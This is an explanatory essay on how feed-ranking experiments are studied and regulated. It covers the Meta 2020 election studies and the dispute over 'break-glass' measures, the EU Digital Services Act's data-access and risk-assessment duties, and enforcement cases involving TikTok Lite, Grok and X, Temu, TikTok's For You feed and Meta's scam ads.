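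The best-known experiment, *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), by Guess and colleagues, gave consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. The researchers had predicted that polarisation on political issues would fall, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*, but they detected no change. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* reports another experiment from the partnership, in which removing political advertisements for six weeks had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarisation or turnout.

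Stroud and Tucker said they didn't know why attitudes had stayed the same, but suggested that a few months might be too short, that the platforms had already existed for many years, or that people also got information elsewhere. The X study suggests another possible reason, that all these participants had already used the algorithm. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more broadly that randomised trials work well for effects on separate individuals, but that polarisation also depends on how people influence each other. As with interference in an A/B test, a larger sample doesn't solve this.

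### The dispute over the emergency measures

Guess and colleagues found that the share of untrustworthy content was 40.9% lower in the control group's algorithmic feed than in the chronological feed. Bagchi and colleagues count 63 emergency "break-glass" changes that altered the control group's feed during the experiment, none of which Guess and colleagues reported. Using other data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after the election.

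A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. Set untrustworthy content in the chronological feed at 100, so that the algorithmic feed scores 59.1. If the emergency measures had cut the algorithmic figure by 24% throughout the experiment, its normal value would be

59.1 / 0.76 ≈ 78

The measures probably began to matter only around election day, 3 November, when 51 of the experiment's 91 days remained. If so, the normal value would be about 68. The ordinary algorithm would still have shown 22% to 32% less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed, and the measures would account for about a fifth to a half of the reported gap. This assumes that the measures caused the whole 24% fall and did not affect the chronological feed. The two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, so the calculation gives only the likely scale of the problem.

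*We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the researchers stood by their results and said they had already warned that the findings were more nuanced than Meta suggested. Their paper had acknowledged that a different ranking system might have produced different results, but that caveat did not mention that the ranking had changed during the experiment. Critics renewed the objection in *Reply to González-Bailón and Lazer*, which says that none of the partnership's original publications explicitly mentioned the measures.

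Outsiders still can't resolve the dispute because they don't know what most of the 63 measures did or when they applied. A leaked memo by congressional investigators, which Jackson helped write, describes 12 of them. One demoted posts in proportion to the probability, estimated by software, that they were hateful or incited violence, so a post rated 60% likely to break the rules would lose 60% of its distribution. Meta ended this measure in early December and restored it after the attack on the Capitol on 6 January. It ended another, which demoted posts with keywords about voter fraud, on 30 November. The shift that Bagchi and colleagues observed lasted until 8 March 2021, so these dates alone can't explain it.

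Bagchi and colleagues point out that platforms don't register changes to their algorithms in advance, as academics do with their experiments. A useful record would give each major change's start and end dates, the countries and share of users affected, and a description of what changed. With such a record, researchers could have compared the effect of the chronological feed before and after the emergency measures began. Publishing every detail at once might help spammers, but a platform could release a short description immediately and the rest a few months later.

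### Why outsiders seldom see a staged rollout

A record of launches would still leave out most staged rollouts, because the platform tests many changes it never launches. To study a test, researchers need to know who was assigned to it, when it ran and what the new version did. Twitter's internal researchers could use its holdout because the company knew which accounts were in it.

Suppose 800 people donate their feeds while a platform tests a new ranking on 1% of users. About eight of them would have the new ranking. If it raises the share of provocative posts in their feeds by 10 percentage points, the average across all 800 rises by only 0.1 points. If that share typically varies by 15 points from person to person, the margin of error on the average is about 1.1 points, so the researchers would not detect the change.

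Even a list of the eight people would not help much, because the margin of error on their average would be about 10.6 points. The list would be useful at the 50% stage, when it would give the researchers two groups of 400 and a margin of about 2.1 points. Without it, they would see the overall average rise by five points but could not tell whether a new ranking or an election debate caused the rise.

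Test accounts face the same difficulty. If the platform gives 1% of accounts the new version and assigns test accounts like any others, a set of 100 has a 63% chance of including at least one with that version. But one odd feed among 100 looks like ordinary variation. The platform's own tests also overlap. A platform that runs 10,000 two-week tests a year has about 380 running at once. If each puts 1% of users on a new version, the average user has nearly four new versions at the same time, and two identical test accounts may see different feeds for reasons unrelated to the audit.

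### Access under European law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers a legal way to get some of the missing data. It covers platforms and search engines used each month by at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. The European Commission added Reddit and Roblox to the list of covered services in August 2026, according to Peers (2026) in *Digital Services Act*.

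Researchers apply directly to the platform for public data under Article 40(12). They must be independent of commercial interests and able to protect the data, but they don't need to belong to a research institution, according to the European Commission's *FAQs* (2025). Public data can show which posts spread widely, but not which version of the ranking each viewer had.

Article 40(4) covers data that platforms don't publish, which can include users' personalised recommendation histories and internal documents, according to the Weizenbaum Institute. A national regulator, called a Digital Services Coordinator, vets each application. Ireland's regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, handles most applications because so many platforms have their European headquarters there. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists the conditions for applicants, which include belonging to a research organisation, disclosing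 their funding, and showing that they need the data to study a systemic risk in the EU. If the regulator approves an application, it sends the platform a formal request, which the platform can ask to amend. Mediation may follow before the researcher gets any data, according to Mondaq.

The process opened on 28 October 2025 and has so far produced very little. In an Irish survey in September 2025, 103 researchers planned to submit a total of 602 requests within a year (Mason Hayes & Curran, *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next*). By May 2026, regulators had received almost 50 requests, and no researcher had obtained data (Brandstätter 2026, *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review*). Regulators still had not approved any applications by mid-September 2026, according to a conference talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller (reported in Bruns 2026, *Making Meaningful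 Use of the EU’s Digital Services Act*).

Access to public data has been easier to get, but it depends heavily on the platform. Bruns reports that X rejects about three-quarters of applications, while TikTok approves about three-quarters.

DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that applied for TikTok's non-public data on the day the process opened. About 80 working days later, the Irish regulator replied that the application had failed on five of seven points, including proof that the researchers were independent of commercial interests and could keep the data secure. These requirements are reasonable for sensitive data, but at that speed an ordinary two-week test would have ended months before researchers received any data.

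Researchers also have to guess what data a platform holds. The Act requires platforms to publish catalogues of their data, but Weller called these catalogues underdeveloped and superficial. Researchers consulted about the rules asked for access to A/B test data. Records of past tests would be especially valuable because the platform has already assigned millions of users at random, which would solve the problem of small samples. But to request them, researchers have to know that the tests took place and persuade a regulator that they need the records to study a systemic risk.

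## What does the law require before and after a launch?

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and before launching any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on those risks. But the Act doesn't define a critical impact or specify which tests to run or whether a small trial counts as a launch. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, has raised such questions in cases against TikTok and X but has not yet settled them.

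### The four duties

The duties apply to the same large services that must give researchers access to data.

| Article | Duty | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| 34 | Assess systemic risks | Every year, and before launching a feature likely to have a critical impact on them |
| 35 | Reduce those risks | Once the platform has identified them |
| 37 | Undergo an independent audit | Every year |
| 42 | Report to regulators and the public | Regulators on completion, the public within three months of the audit report |

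Article 34 groups systemic risks into four kinds: illegal content, damage to fundamental rights, damage to elections and public security, and harm to people's health and well-being, especially that of minors. The platform must judge how severe and probable each risk is, and how its recommender and moderation systems affect it. For several of these risks the Act refers to "actual or foreseeable negative effects", so a platform can't excuse a foreseeable harm by showing that it had a different aim. An effect that nobody could have foreseen would enter the next yearly assessment, after it had happened.

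Under Article 35, the platform's countermeasures must be reasonable, proportionate and effective. The article lists testing and adapting recommender systems among the possible measures, but the platform chooses which ones suit its risks. The article also requires attention to fundamental rights such as freedom of expression. A platform that lowers its removal threshold to catch more hate speech must therefore also consider the permitted posts it will remove.

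Auditors then check whether the platform has complied. The Commission's audit rules, published on EUR-Lex, forbid the platform from interfering with the audit or its conclusions. If the auditors recommend changes, the platform must publish a response. But audits are yearly, so a new feature may be live for months before an auditor examines it.

The European Commission has confirmed in guidance that platforms must also publish their pre-launch assessments, but can do so with that year's other reports. An assessment finished just after one year's publication date could therefore stay unpublished for about a year. Platforms may remove confidential or security-sensitive passages, but they must visibly mark each gap and justify it to regulators.

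### Which changes need an assessment first?

A scheme that pays people to watch videos is plainly a new feature. It is less clear whether "functionalities" in the Act includes new ranking weights, which users can't see. On a narrow reading, a company could introduce a change as large as Facebook's "meaningful social interactions" without assessing it first. The yearly assessment would still cover the change, because that duty expressly includes algorithmic systems, but perhaps not until months after the launch.

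Official descriptions of the threshold also differ. The Commission's guidance refers to features likely to have "an impact on the risks", without the word "critical". The European Board for Digital Services (2026), through which national regulators work with the Commission, uses the phrase both with and without "critical" in the same report. Almost any ranking change has some impact, so without "critical" the duty could cover thousands of changes a year. The omission is probably loose wording, since guidance can't rewrite the Act, but it makes it harder for a team to decide whether its change qualifies.

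A 1% test on a platform with 45 million EU users exposes 450,000 people to the change, which is a good reason to assess the risks before even a small trial. But the trial also produces much of the evidence that a good assessment needs. A platform that runs thousands of tests a year could not write a full report before each one, though few of those tests would involve a critical impact.

The most sensible reading of the Act is that platforms should assess a trial by the effects the feature would have at full launch. Otherwise, a platform could expand a dangerous feature from 1% to 5% to 10% and argue at each step that the extra impact was too small to count. The platform could base its first assessment on offline checks and shadow mode, then revise it with the trial results before expanding. This approach would fit the Act's purpose, but neither its text nor the cases so far establish that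 platforms must follow it.

Like a guardrail margin, a threshold applied to each change separately can miss gradual harm, because many changes may each add too little harm to seem critical. The yearly assessment could detect this harm, provided the platform compares its current service with last year's or with a holdout that received none of the changes.

### TikTok Lite

The first test of the pre-launch duty came in April 2024, when TikTok launched an app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. According to Lacourt (2024) in *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok*, adult users could earn points by watching videos, liking posts, following creators and inviting friends, then exchange them for Amazon vouchers, PayPal gift cards or coins to tip creators. The Commission worried that the scheme could be addictive, particularly for children, because it suspected TikTok had no effective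 way to check users' ages.

| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 April | The Commission demands TikTok's risk assessment within 24 hours |
| 22 April | TikTok still hasn't provided it, despite an extension, and the Commission opens proceedings and threatens to suspend the scheme |
| 24 April | TikTok suspends the scheme voluntarily |
| 5 August | The Commission makes TikTok's promise to withdraw the scheme permanently legally binding, and closes the case |

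The case took 105 days and was the first the Commission closed under the Act, according to the European Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024). TikTok also promised not to launch any other scheme that would get around the withdrawal. Breaking either promise would itself breach the Act and could lead to a fine.

The scheme had reached only two of the EU's 27 countries, so the Commission clearly didn't think a platform could wait for an EU-wide launch before assessing the risks. But TikTok Lite had launched publicly in those two countries, so the case provides little guidance on a randomised test of 1% of users. The Commission also closed the case without finding a breach, which left its interpretation of the duty untested.

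The case also did not establish whether the scheme was addictive. Thierry Breton, the commissioner responsible at the time, said only that it "could have had very addictive consequences". An ordinary A/B test might have made the scheme look like a success, because the scheme paid people for the same actions that platforms count as engagement. To look for compulsive use, TikTok would have needed other measures, such as late-night viewing, failed attempts to stop, or continued viewing after the rewards ended.

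Withdrawing the scheme so early prevented any harm from growing but also ended the chance to measure it. That loss was acceptable for a feature aimed so directly at increasing use, especially since TikTok could have gathered evidence in a smaller trial before the launch.

### Grok and X's recommender

X's case concerns both a visible feature and a change to ranking. In late 2025 and early 2026, users could ask Grok, the AI chatbot built into X, to alter photographs of real people. Some used it to make images of children undressed or in sexual poses. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) reports that at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images were generated and spread on the platform.

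The Commission opened formal proceedings on 26 January 2026 to examine whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features, according to the European Commission's *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). It is also examining whether X sent it a risk report before launching features "with a critical impact on X's risk profile". That phrase is weak evidence that the Commission interprets the threshold by comparing the platform's overall risks with and without the feature.

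Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has produced mentioned Grok as a possible risk. She argues that this was a mistake because Grok is either part of X's service or a system related to it, and the Act covers both. The argument is persuasive for a chatbot that people use inside X, but the Commission has not yet ruled on it. If platforms could choose which built-in tools to leave out, they could avoid assessing their riskiest features.

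One of X's reports rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item" and described the controls as managed. That rating may have seemed defensible if X wrote the report before Grok could edit photographs. The pre-launch duty exists because a new feature can make an earlier rating obsolete.

X could have found this risk before the launch without an A/B test, by having testers check whether Grok refused requests to undress people in photographs. No user would have been exposed to the results. Such checks may have been inadequate because Grok's safety team was small. Vergnolle, citing internal documents reported by the Washington Post, writes that the team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

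On the same day in January, the Commission widened an investigation of X's recommender system begun in December 2023. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* reports that the investigation now includes X's announced switch to a recommender based on Grok. This part is closer to a ranking team's ordinary work, because a new model can change everyone's feed without adding a visible feature. But the Commission's announcement mentions a missing pre-launch report only in connection with Grok's features, so the case may not resolve whether replacing a ranking model requires one.

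The Grok investigation was still open on 3 December 2026, when Vergnolle published her analysis. The Commission had not ruled on the recommender by late May either, since its decision against the online marketplace Temu that month was its first finding of non-compliance under the risk assessment rules. Meanwhile, X introduced a new ranking model in April and the boost for friends' posts in July. Any decision will therefore concern a system that X has already changed several times.

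### What risk reports reveal about tests

Platforms' published reports describe many safeguards but provide little evidence that they work. TikTok's 2025 report, for example, discusses a well-known unintended effect of recommender systems, in which someone watches a sad video and the system recommends many more. TikTok acknowledges that a series of such videos may harm well-being even if each one follows its rules.

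TikTok's main safeguard is "dispersion", which uses models to avoid recommending too many similar videos on sensitive themes. *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) mainly criticizes TikTok for not disclosing how much repetition it tolerates or how often users still get a series of such videos. TikTok writes only that it "adjusts risk tolerance based on the latest information".

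TikTok rates the risk as medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. Its evidence includes the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on suicide, self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion applies to videos that TikTok permits, so removals can't show whether it works. The rating also covers a broad category that includes excessive use and comparing oneself with others, so a reader can't tell how TikTok rated repeated recommendations alone. Isola notes that TikTok measures its tools for users by how many people adopt them, not by what the tools achieve.

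A short account of a randomised test would be much more informative. Suppose TikTok withheld dispersion from 100,000 randomly chosen adults for two weeks, and 8% of them received at least five videos on the same sensitive theme within an hour, compared with 5% of 100,000 adults who still had dispersion. TikTok could then report that dispersion reduced the share by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.2 points. Readers would also learn that one user in 20 still received such a series with dispersion on. TikTok may have run tests like this, but its report doesn't include the results.

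The European Board for Digital Services reports that some civil society groups want platforms to publish results from A/B tests of features linked to systemic risks, such as recommender systems. A company could still publish only its most favorable results, or run small tests that were unlikely to detect harm. A useful disclosure would therefore include the number of users, the length of the test, the margins of error and the harms the team had decided in advance to measure. It would also include tests that led the company to abandon a change.

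### The Board's report and its critics

The Board's report, published on 1 July 2026, draws on the risk assessments of 23 platforms and two search engines. The Act requires the report to identify best practices for reducing risks, but for the second year running the Board named none. The Board explains that the Act is still at an early stage and that later editions of the report will draw on enforcement cases. It also warns that a safeguard may be common because it is cheap, and that a platform's mention of a screen-time tool doesn't show that the tool works.

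That caution is justified, since endorsing an untested measure could encourage every platform to copy it. But the Board could have compared the evidence for different measures without endorsing any. For example, it could have separated safeguards that platforms had tested in randomised trials from those they had introduced without such trials.

Watolla (2026), in *Identifying and assessing systemic risks and mitigation measures*, similarly criticized the Board's first report as largely a descriptive compilation. She found that it listed safeguards without judging whether they were effective or proportionate, and rarely made clear which source supported which claim. The second report has a long list of sources but still evaluates none of the safeguards.

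Watolla's criticism that the first report covered only risks that had already materialised is less convincing. The sentence she quotes in support, that the report "does not present an overview of risks that would have materialised", seems to mean the opposite. The Board's second report repeats that sentence just after distinguishing a risk of harm from harm that has occurred.

Her comparison of the platforms' own reports shows a more basic problem, which is that they have no common scale for severity. In 2024, LinkedIn, Meta, TikTok and X rated severity on five levels, Pinterest on four and Snapchat on three, while Google used no scale. Facebook placed child sexual abuse material in tier 5 before its safeguards and tier 2 after them. A reader can't tell from these ratings whether the safeguards cut people's exposure by 20% or 90%, or whether Facebook's tier 2 is better than Pinterest's "low".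 Prevalence estimates with margins of error would allow these comparisons for at least some risks.

Some platforms also describe the risks mainly as the result of user behaviour. X's 2024 report emphasised "bad actors" who misuse the service, and TikTok attributes some risks to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform". Both descriptions are partly true, but the Act covers the design of the service as well as its misuse. A team that blames users for an outcome is less likely to test whether a different ranking would reduce it.

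### How much should stay confidential?

Regulators see more than the public does, because platforms send them the complete reports. In September 2023, the European Commission refused a request for X's risk assessment. The applicant complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. In its reply, the Commission argued that releasing a report early could harm an investigation, interfere with the audit and discourage platforms from including sensitive information. X published a version on 27 November 2024, 14 months after the request.

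The worry about candour is reasonable, because a company that expects immediate publicity may avoid writing down that a test found harm. Facebook's internal research became public mainly through leaks. However, this worry is a better reason to delay publishing test results than to keep them secret permanently.

The Commission says it checks whether platforms have removed too much from their public reports, and that it may treat unjustified gaps as a breach. But this check can't reveal a test that the platform left out of both the public and complete reports. To find such a test, the Commission would have to request the platform's internal experiment records.

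### Enforcement

In its Temu decision of 28 May 2026, nearly three years after the duties began to apply to the first large platforms, the Commission concluded that Temu had failed to assess diligently the risk of illegal products on its marketplace. A platform can therefore break the law by assessing a risk badly, even before anyone decides whether its safeguards were adequate.

The Commission has since applied the same reasoning to recommender systems. On 6 November 2026 it announced a preliminary finding that TikTok had neither properly assessed nor reduced the risk of harmful series of videos in its For You feed (*Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*). Isola thinks that other platforms with similar feeds will also have to examine what users see after a first video and whether their safeguards interrupt the series. A test that scores each recommendation separately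 would miss this effect, because each video may be harmless alone.

TikTok can still contest the finding. It called an earlier finding, made in February 2026 about features such as infinite scroll, "categorically false and entirely meritless" (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*). Fines can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. TikTok's parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped for sales of up to $186 billion in 2025. Sales at that level would put the maximum fine at about $11 billion.

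A case against Meta suggests that yearly assessments can become routine without reducing a risk. On 3 December 2026 the European Commission announced a preliminary finding that Meta had failed to protect Facebook and Instagram users from scam advertisements. The risk had remained largely unchanged over Meta's first four yearly assessments, according to *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026). Scammers adapt, so some of Meta's work could have succeeded even though the overall risk barely changed. But the Commission also found that Meta had not adequately examined tactics that scammers used repeatedly, such as fake endorsements by public figures, and had given users poor tools for reporting the advertisements. Meta has the right to examine the evidence and reply before the Commission makes a final decision.
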